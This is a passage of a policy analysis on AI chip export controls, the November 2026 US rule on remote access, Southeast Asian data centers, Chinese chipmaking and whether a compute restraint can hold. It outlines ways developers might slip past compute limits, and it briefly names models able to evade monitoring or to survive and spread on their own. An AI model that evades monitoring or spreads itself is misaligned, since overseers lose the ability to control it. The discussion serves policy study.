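Even if the accusation is true, it does not settle whether anybody broke the law. If a Thai or Singaporean company bought the chips legally and rented them to Moonshot, the bureau's opinions of 2009 and 2014 suggest that the rental itself needed no license. If Moonshot bought them through a subsidiary, or if somebody lied to the exporter about the buyer, the purchase was a violation. The legal argument has continued, and Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the November rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal.

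The accusation also came too late to prevent the model from being trained. American intelligence may be good at finding out afterwards who trained on which chips, and that would help to punish a provider, but a restraint requires this information while the training run can still be stopped.

European governments depend less on Washington than Malaysia's or Thailand's do, and most European countries can import AI chips without an American license. But they are also more likely than most to join a restraint, and their well-funded regulators could ask data center operators about their customers. A developer that wanted to avoid attention would have little reason to prefer Europe unless Southeast Asian providers could no longer offer it enough chips.

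### Attempts to close the gap before November

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled items much as it regulates exports. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The House had passed a similar bill in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. The new bill had not become law when the department acted on its own in November. Wen (2026) reports in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that lawmakers were then trying to add several export control measures to the annual defense bill.

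The same month as the House vote, the department made a small change for chips shipped to China rather than rented abroad. Exporters who apply to sell H200s there must list the remote users they expect, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The lists give officials some information about who will use the chips, but only for sales that need a license under that policy.

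By August the US government was reviewing Chinese access to chips in foreign data centers, and Nvidia had reportedly set a 51 percent rule for its cloud partners. Nvidia is well placed to impose such limits because providers depend on it for the next generation of chips. But a limit on the share of capacity or ownership does not cap the total. A provider that kept 51 percent of a 100,000-chip cluster for other customers could still rent 49,000 chips to a single Chinese developer, enough for a large training run. Nvidia can also relax its policy at any time, and it profits from selling to fast-growing cloud companies.

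### The interim rule of November 16

The Commerce Department issued its rule a week after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia. According to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026), Huang's exit had increased concerns about renting Nvidia chips through Southeast Asian data centers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which also directed the bureau to issue it. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen the bureau issue a rule that others had written. Earlier in the year, the head of the bureau had reportedly pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.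 A count of jurisdictions treats the United States as one actor, but its chip policy can depend on which part of the government is in charge.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026, RIN 0694-AK50) creates two main license requirements.

| | Remote access | Shipments to countries with a high risk of diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Data centers anywhere outside the United States | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
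| What needs a license | Supplying advanced AI chips for a data center that gives covered companies a "significant volume" of compute | Sending advanced AI chips to these countries or transferring them within one |
| Main exception | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media | Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, with reporting |

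The rule covers the same companies as the 2023 headquarters rule, mainly Chinese firms and their foreign subsidiaries. The bureau will decide applications for remote access case by case, so the rule does not ban these rentals. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five.

A significant volume means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800, and the threshold is about 760 H100s. If the 300 servers in the suitcase story each held eight such chips, the usual number, they would have held 2,400 in total, about three times the threshold.

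That threshold is low for a measure aimed at frontier training. By the MIRI draft's figures, 760 H100s would take about 16 days to perform 10²⁴ operations and more than ten months to match Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Developers could still use clusters below the threshold for research or small models, but they couldn't train anything near today's frontier in a reasonable time.

Splitting a large run across several sites would do little to avoid the license requirement. The rule counts data centers together if a network links them so that they work as a single unit. A developer could rent 700 chips at each of ten separate sites without a license, but if it connected them for a single run, they would count as one cluster of 7,000.

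### Knowledge, changes of use and recommender systems

The remote access requirement depends on what the supplier knows. Under US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by refusing to ask. The rule directs data centers, chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers, including for indirect Chinese ownership. A careful shell company could still deceive an honest provider, particularly if its nominal owners live in a third country.

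The rule also covers chips that change use after they arrive. If a Malaysian data center installs chips for a Japanese bank and later gives a Chinese developer enough of them to pass the threshold, the data center needs a license at that point. Morrison Foerster adds that foreign manufacturers can't avoid the rule by building the chips into their own equipment. US export law often exempts foreign products with only a small share of American content, but this rule does not.

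The exception for recommender systems may be the hardest part to enforce. ByteDance needs many chips to decide which videos people see on TikTok, and the same chips can train a language model. An inspector would have to check what the chips are computing, since the building, the customer and the hardware could all stay the same. If the customer switched from recommendations to a language model without telling the provider, the provider might notice a change in how the chips communicate, but only if it was monitoring them.

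### The legal basis and the dates

The bureau's main legal authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), another rule of the same month, explains that section 1753 of the act authorizes the bureau to regulate exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. The act does not mention cloud rentals, but it defines a transfer within a country to include a change in the use or user of an item, even when the item stays in the same building. This lets the bureau regulate many rentals without declaring that remote access is an export.

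The argument is weaker for data centers that served Chinese customers before the rule, because their use of the chips hasn't changed. The bureau gives these centers 90 days to obtain a license "or face future export restrictions". An operator that never wants another American chip could ignore this threat, at least until the US government found other ways to punish it. The Remote Access Security Act would cover the access itself, which would remove much of the doubt.

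The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, when the government published it in the Federal Register. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and existing data centers have until February 17. The bureau could move this fast because the act lets it impose export rules without asking for comments first. A later administration could withdraw the rule just as quickly.

The rule also repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its unenforced control on the weights of powerful closed models. The United States now restricts access to the chips but has no special export classification for the models trained on them.

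### The first weeks in Malaysia

Malaysia's trade minister said on November 18 that operators should comply with an American rule covering data centers in Malaysia, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He said this even though the country had a lot to lose. It approved 385.7 billion ringgit ($92.1 billion) of data center investment between 2021 and mid-2026, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026).

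On November 24, the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on its trade blacklist. Malaysia's trade ministry had the country's investment agency tell data centers not to host these companies, lease them space or provide them with services. The ministry said Malaysia would not let others use the country to get around export controls.

Investors reacted before regulators had done much. Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company in the data center business, fell by as much as 19 percent on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that investors had not pulled out but that projects dependent on Chinese customers could have trouble getting funding. The former project manager thought up to half the capacity signed for in Southeast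 Asia might never be built.

These reactions to an expected loss of chips came within days. They are good evidence that a host state with large American investments will side with its chip supplier when the two governments are not asking for much. Malaysia gave up only seven named companies and kept the rest of its Chinese business. China and Singapore each accounted for about 38 billion ringgit of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 60 billion from the United States. If Washington refused most licenses after February 17, Malaysia would have to decide whether to cut off customers who already have contracts, and Beijing might object.

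Under the bureau's rule, host states that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the American export system. Their companies can also be put on the blacklist. A government whose economy depends on exports might fear the import restrictions more than the loss of chips.

### Dependence on the host and the supplier

Renting chips abroad lets a developer train outside its home state's data centers, so a government that watches only the clusters on its own soil will miss the run. But the developer then depends on a host that can cut the power, a provider that can end the contract and a supplier that can refuse the next shipment. Whether renting escapes control depends mainly on whether the governments involved know about the run.

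Suppose the home, host, provider's and supplier states each have a 50 percent chance of discovering a forbidden run and a 60 percent chance of stopping it if they know about it. If they discover and decide independently, the chance that at least one of them stops the run is 76 percent. But they may all rely on the same customer records. If a false name deceives either all four or none of them, the chance falls to 49 percent. If each instead looks for its own evidence and tells the others what it finds, the chance rises to 91 percent. An agreement that made members share what they learn about large rentals could therefore do more good than additional penalties.

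The answer also depends on whether the developer's own government wants the training run to happen. If China had accepted a restraint, its government would be the strongest barrier to a Chinese developer renting chips in Thailand, because the managers, most of the money and the finished model would be within its reach. Beijing already watches its AI companies' foreign dealings closely. Renting abroad would then mainly help small developers whose spending nobody checks, though there would be many of them if the restraint set a low limit.

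If China were the holdout, rented clusters abroad would be less useful to it than chips at home, because other governments could cut off access. A Chinese planner who expected a long dispute would want to own the hardware. But a developer needs a rented cluster only until the training run ends. If the host governments took three months to agree on a cutoff, a two-month run would be over and the weights would be in China.

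A host state that refuses the restraint matters most when it already has many chips, because it could keep renting them to anyone after an embargo. Only a few states have clusters large enough to make this a serious danger if the limit is near the frontier, but dozens do if the limit is as low as the MIRI draft's.

### American developers and sites in the Gulf

The November rule does not limit American developers. Stan explains that in the five listed countries, suppliers that file monthly reports can send chips to companies with an American parent without a license. If Congress later limited training at home, an American developer might therefore try to use a cluster it already rents abroad.

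The Gulf has some of the most suitable sites. OpenAI and G42 have planned a one-gigawatt data center in the United Arab Emirates, and xAI has planned a 500-megawatt one in Saudi Arabia with Humain, a state-backed company. By the earlier estimate of power per chip, a gigawatt could supply about 700,000 H100s, more than enough for a frontier training run that engineers could control from San Francisco.

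Whether renting chips abroad would evade an American limit depends on how Congress worded it. A law that applied only to training "in the United States" might not cover the run. A law against directing a training run from the United States would, because the engineers, their managers and the company's bank accounts would still be there. In this respect, renting chips abroad is less effective than moving there. To avoid the second law, OpenAI would also have to send its key staff to Abu Dhabi, and a duty on American citizens could still apply to them there.

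Washington also has power over the chips in the Gulf. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule restores earlier license requirements for several groups of countries, one of which includes the UAE and Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or the equivalent, to each of G42 and Humain, provided both met strict security and reporting requirements. The department could add a limit on training to later licenses. Imposing one on chips that have already arrived would be harder, unless the original license allowed for it, but both countries want many more chips than they have.

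The Emirates would have some bargaining power too, because they have invested heavily in American AI companies and Washington wants to keep them from turning to Chinese suppliers. An administration that had accepted a limit reluctantly might also be tempted to let a friendly state host what it had forbidden at home. The other countries that had agreed to the limit would be right to ask the United States to count foreign clusters its companies use as if they were on American soil.

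President Trump may reduce the number of such clusters for other reasons. In November he announced a plan to restrict American companies from building data centers overseas, to keep AI infrastructure in the United States. The details and timing remain open, though analysts cited by Xinhua refer to a proposed tax. Kenanga Research, a Malaysian firm, estimates that American cloud companies could bring home only about 36 percent of their overseas capacity, because some customers need data centers nearby, some countries require local ones and the United States is short of power. If that is right, an American limit would still have to cover the capacity that stays abroad.

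## Whether the number of governments that matter will stay small

As of 2026, the count is two home states and five or six supplier states. It could grow if large clusters spread to more countries, or if training a dangerous model comes to need far fewer chips. China's efforts to make its own advanced chips could also weaken the other suppliers, even if the number of home states stayed at two.

### Huawei's chips

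Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, designs the Ascend chips that are China's main alternative to Nvidia's. By July 2026 Chinese chips made up more than half of the country's AI chip market, but Nvidia still dominated frontier training, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). Huawei executive Eric Xu has since said that Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, as ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports. These sales are weak evidence of the chips' quality, because Washington restricted Nvidia's exports and Beijing kept out most of the H200s China could have had.

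Individual Ascend chips are still well behind Nvidia's. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) estimates that the Ascend 910C runs language models at 60 to 70 percent of the speed of an H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. On the low-precision arithmetic that suits newer Nvidia chips, the 910C has about a seventh of the B300's throughput. The later Ascend 950PR is better suited to running models than to training them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

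Huawei plans to release a training chip, the Ascend 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026) reports that the company says each Ascend 960 chip is about twice as good as its predecessor. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that it would still trail Nvidia's best. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, and has presented a design that links a million processors. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) notes that Huawei also admitted it cannot make enough chips to meet demand. A government that badly wanted a model could use more chips and electricity, so weak chips make breaking a limit more expensive but do not prevent it.

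SMIC makes the 950PR with DUV machines. It does not publish the resulting yields (the share of chips on a wafer that work), but American Affairs describes them as often low and inconsistent. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield for Ascend chips was close to 40 percent, about double the figure a year earlier. A rise from 40 to 60 percent would give SMIC 50 percent more working chips from the same machines, provided Huawei had enough memory for them.

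### Memory and lithography

Memory is the tighter constraint. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company yet makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume, although Huawei ships chips with its own HBM and has not named the manufacturer.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output of computing power could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028 Chinese production would narrow the gap in HBM to 11 times, but Nvidia's better designs would widen the gap in computing power per gigabyte to 9 times, so Nvidia's total output would still be about 100 times Huawei's. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China made that year, its output would rise to about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

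Chinese factories that could never catch up with Nvidia might still supply a holdout with enough chips to break a fixed limit. If Nvidia made 20 million H100 equivalents in 2028, somewhat more than the whole world had at the end of 2025, one percent of that would be 200,000. That is very little in a commercial race, but it would be enough for the two-month run of 10²⁷ operations in the earlier example.

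China has progressed faster in lithography than some forecasters expected. A state-backed company in Shanghai has begun producing immersion DUV machines, and SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT were due to receive the first ones in 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, notes that only a month earlier the AI Futures Project had predicted that commercial-scale production would begin in the mid-2030s. That forecast may still be right, because James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese production at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, and *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes this as a move toward limited commercial deployment.

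EUV is much further off. China has a prototype machine that has not made any chips. In October 2026 a Shanghai startup showed a 15-watt EUV light source and said that 90 percent of it was Chinese, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). The light sources in ASML's commercial machines produce several hundred watts, and the startup's source is three to five years from mass production. The light source is also only one part of an EUV machine, which has more than 100,000 components, and ASML's network has 5,100 suppliers, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

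### If China no longer needs foreign suppliers

If China overcame these obstacles, the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would lose their ability to slow its chip supply. The number of governments that have to accept a restraint would not change, because China is already a home state with enough chips to break most limits. But the other governments would have fewer ways to pressure China if persuasion failed.

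The number of suppliers could also grow if China exports AI chips. The Straits Times reports that Huawei is exploring sales in countries such as Malaysia and Egypt. In the earlier example, the chance that at least one of four indispensable suppliers would cut off a holdout was 76 percent. If the holdout could buy Chinese chips instead, a complete cutoff would require China to refuse as well. If the chance of that is 30 percent, the chance of a complete cutoff falls to 23 percent. This is not a near-term danger while Huawei cannot meet demand at home. It would matter most if China stayed outside a restraint. If China joined, its independent chip industry would add to the pressure on everyone else.

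### How much compute a frontier model needs

Whether a country could host a frontier training run depends on the run's size, which developers usually keep secret. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer wrote on December 4 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. That figure includes training after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

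Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded that laws that apply only above 10²⁶ operations may miss capable models, and Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. The EU's AI Act already uses 10²⁵ to identify models that may pose systemic risks. McCandlish also said that Anthropic probably trains more efficiently than its competitors, so another developer might need more compute for an equally good model.

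At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days, and 10,000 would need four months. Real training runs are often less efficient and could take two or three times as long. All the chips Anthropic had in use at the end of 2025 could have done the same work in about a day, but the company used most of its computing power for other things, such as serving customers and running experiments. A newcomer with 10,000 chips could therefore carry out the final run but not the research that made it possible, unless it got the methods from publications, defectors or theft.

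The word "most" allows for larger models. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, guesses that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that the model whose pretraining the company has postponed until January will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. Nesov is an outsider and had to cut an earlier estimate for 2027 after Anthropic's disclosure.

### Clusters outside the United States and China

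Barnett notes that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Applying the 18 percent share from October 2026 to the world total at the end of 2025 gives about 3 million H100 equivalents outside the two home states, enough for thirty clusters of 100,000. If the world's stock doubled in a year and the share stayed the same, these countries would gain another 3 million.

Some of the largest known plans would put enough chips in one country for a frontier training run. The table is based on the assumptions that each buyer connects all its chips in a single cluster and that one Nvidia Blackwell chip has the computing power of two and a half H100s.

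| Buyer | Chips | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 (UAE) or Humain (Saudi Arabia) | 35,000 each, approved in 2025 | 14 days | 7 months |
| Naver (South Korea) | 60,000, announced in 2025 | 8 days | 4 months |
| One planned EU "AI gigafactory" | About 100,000 | 5 days | 2 to 3 months |

An embargo after delivery would therefore come too late to stop runs at 10²⁶, though it could still hold back later, larger models.

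Chips alone would not make most of these countries holdouts. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have no developer near the frontier, and much of their planned data center capacity is for American companies. The US government could order those companies to switch off their servers, although the host government could seize the buildings. Malaysia has large data centers but depends on foreign customers to train models there.

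South Korea is a stronger candidate for a third home state, since it ranked third in notable models in 2025 and dominates production of high-bandwidth memory. Europe has Mistral and could combine several countries' resources. Both depend on American military protection and would be more likely than most to follow a restraint that the United States had accepted. But if the United States refused a restraint, they might want frontier models of their own.

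For a limit near today's frontier, the spread of chips adds perhaps a handful of governments whose consent matters, and most of them already had to consent as suppliers or hosts.

### Smuggled chips

Smugglers have so far mainly moved chips to China, which was already in the count. Epoch AI estimates that they had brought in 660,000 H100 equivalents, which make China a more capable holdout without increasing the number of holdouts.

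Nobody has a full list of where these chips are, which is the larger problem for a restraint. Barnett notes that smuggled chips may have no formal records, so investigators cannot find them by tracing payments and shipments. A government that joined a restraint would have to search for chips its own companies had hidden from American investigators, and then convince its rivals that it had found them all.

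A small leak to another country would also be dangerous. If 1 percent of those chips ended up in a state outside the agreement, that state would have 6,600 H100 equivalents, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in about six months. No public estimate shows how many smuggled chips have gone to countries other than China.

### When a small cluster is enough

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. That estimate is low. Barnett cites estimates as high as sixtyfold a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate about sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

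If the compute needed to match today's frontier models falls by a factor of r each year, a cluster one hundredth the size of today's frontier clusters would be enough after ln(100) / ln(r) years. If r is 6, that is about 2.6 years. If today's model takes 100,000 H100s, an equally capable one would then take 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the MIRI draft. Dozens of governments could afford a cluster of that size.

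The last column of the table shows when a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, could do the job in a year. Such a cluster could perform about 5 × 10²³ operations in a year, which is 1/200 of 10²⁶.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | One hundredth of the compute is enough after | 16 H100s are enough after |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 4.8 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 3.0 years |
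| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.3 years |

These times may be too short for small clusters. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large runs more than small ones. In a made-up example, one technique makes training 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰. Davidson thinks this barely cuts against a software intelligence explosion, partly because companies probably measure their progress every few months at the scale they are then using. It matters more for a developer limited to a hundredth of the compute. If efficiency at that scale improved at half the logarithmic rate, or about 2.4-fold a year, the 2.6 years would become 5.1.

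AI systems that do research could shorten the times instead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI helps with the work. METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative because Anthropic redacted it. If the compute needed also fell twice as fast, a sixfold yearly reduction would become 36-fold, and the 2.6 years would shrink to 1.3.

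A cap on compute would leave much of this progress untouched. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of overall AI progress. A cap would slow researchers somewhat because they need compute for experiments, but they could do many useful experiments below it.

### Limits on ability instead of compute

Governments could try to avoid the problem by limiting what a model can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that developers agree on shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. They would not cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor their models.

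Kaplan supports shared measures but warns that loss alone would be a poor limit, because later training can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A limit on loss could also push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which may carry greater risks. Anthropic instead proposes combining tests of what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building the next models.

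Limits on what models can do would not become outdated as algorithms improved. But inspectors would need access to a company's models to measure their capabilities, whereas they can count chips from outside the company. Getting this access may be feasible for eight known developers in two countries. It would not help against a developer nobody knew about, so governments would still have to find computing clusters.

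### Training across distant sites

A developer could also avoid limits on cluster size by spreading a run over many sites. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo that needs far less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps. The sites then send each other their changes, average them and continue training from the combined model.

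The largest public runs of this kind are still small. In November 2024 the startup Prime Intellect completed a model with 10 billion parameters on one trillion tokens, using up to 112 H100s on three continents. That took about 6 × 10²² operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Lidin and colleagues, whose 2026 work Barnett cites, trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. This took nearly 5 × 10²³ operations, eight times as many but only about one two-hundredth of 10²⁶.

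Large companies also train across several data centers, as Google did for its Gemini Ultra model in 2023. Those sites are easier to find because they are large and are connected by expensive, dedicated links.

Hiding a large run in small pieces would be harder, but not obviously impossible. If 200 clusters of 16 H100s worked together without losing efficiency, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in a year. At the 2025 price, the 3,200 chips would cost about $100 million. If the clusters were spread evenly over twenty countries, each government would see at most ten, all of them legal under the draft's size limit. The operator would lose some efficiency to slow connections and would have to keep many people quiet.

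Barnett suggests limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, which would make it harder to train a large model there. Governments could also lower the permitted size of clusters, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic or rely on their intelligence agencies. Each option has drawbacks, and a competent operator could disguise the traffic. Lower size limits would also force more governments to inspect more of their own companies and universities.

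### The frontier's rising needs

One reply is that the leading models will keep improving. If Nesov is right about the model due to begin training in January, it will use 15 times the 10²⁶ operations that were enough for most of the Claude models of 2026. A country with 1,000 chips could eventually match those older models, but by then the leaders would have much better ones. On this view, the governments that matter are those with the largest clusters, and there will still be few of them.

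*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because its real advantage over China is about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a few months of research. As AI takes over more work, extra compute means more AI researchers and workers. This is a good reason to look at relative compute in a contest over economic or military strength, including when a small state hopes to catch up.

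The reply fails if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability. A model with enough skill in biology to guide a small group through making a dangerous virus is just as dangerous when better models exist elsewhere. If the largest clusters grow fourfold a year and algorithms improve sixfold a year, a developer that always has one hundredth of the leaders' compute gains 24-fold a year in effective compute and passes today's frontier after about 1.4 years. It then has the skill that worried governments, although it is still as far behind the leaders as before.

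Better models might help defend against attacks, for instance by speeding up vaccines or finding security flaws before attackers do. This is the most serious argument for letting the leaders continue, and its strength depends on whether defense can keep up in each field. But the argument is incompatible with a strict limit, because the leaders would stop at the limit while better algorithms let more and more governments reach it.

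The argument between backslashN and Nesov on LessWrong depends on the same point. backslashN sees Anthropic's figure as bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to be dangerous. Nesov answers that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. Nobody knows that number. If it is 10²⁸ operations today and falls sixfold each year, it would reach 10²⁴ in 5.1 years, or in half that time if it starts at 10²⁶.

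### Which losses governments could reverse

Barnett asks what would make it impossible for a government to adopt a restraint it later wanted. *The Closing Window* describes 15 ways to lose that option and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips | Better algorithms |
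| Influence of AI companies | Losing track of new chip production | New training methods, or gains from running models for longer |
| States refusing inspections | Better distributed training | Training a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Weak deterrence and enforcement | Failed limits on research | Releasing such a model |
| | Society's dependence on AI | Releasing a model that can survive and spread on its own |
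| | Geopolitical changes | |

Barnett calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could directly cause a catastrophe, be modified into a model that would, or help build one. This includes models that substantially speed up AI research. Training such a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it might take only a few. Once it was released, governments would have to watch nearly every owner of AI chips, so cooperation from two home states would be far from enough.

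Some of the ratings are debatable. The paper's table rates the loss of existing chips as difficult to reverse, but its text says that widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible. The difference probably depends on who has the chips. A determined government can search a few hundred hidden sites, but it has little hope of recovering chips from thousands of owners in countries that won't cooperate.

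Geopolitical change most directly affects how many governments matter. Barnett thinks a restraint could plausibly start with the United States and China, with each bringing in its allies. That would become harder if AI development spread to more countries, or if more states stopped aligning with either power. A war between the two would probably rule out an agreement.

Barnett's proposals are mostly things governments could do before they agree on any limit:

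- Find existing stockpiles of AI chips, enforce export controls against smugglers and require new chips to prove their location in order to work.
- Sell fewer chips to small buyers and let them use large data centers over the cloud.
- Keep advanced chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections.
- Develop ways to tell training from other uses of a chip.
- Make developers report capabilities, incidents and chips, and protect whistleblowers.
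- Begin sharing information between the United States and China, such as the locations of major data centers.

Some of these proposals would directly keep the number of relevant governments down. A thousand small customers who share ten monitored data centers are easier to govern than a thousand who own clusters. The cloud proposal works only if providers know their customers, and not knowing them was the weakness of rented chips in Southeast Asia. A drawback of restricting chipmaking equipment is that it gives China another reason to build a supply chain that foreigners cannot interrupt.

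Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model will first be able to drive AI research by itself. Barnett therefore advises governments to act early instead of waiting for a clear warning. The proposals would cost little compared with a halt, and several would be useful even to a government that never wanted one. But they mainly protect the ability to control hardware. They would not restrict research, so algorithms would keep improving, which Barnett counts among the losses that are almost impossible to reverse. If algorithmic efficiency keeps growing sixfold a year, 16 H100s could train a model like most of Anthropic's 2026 releases by about the end of 2029.
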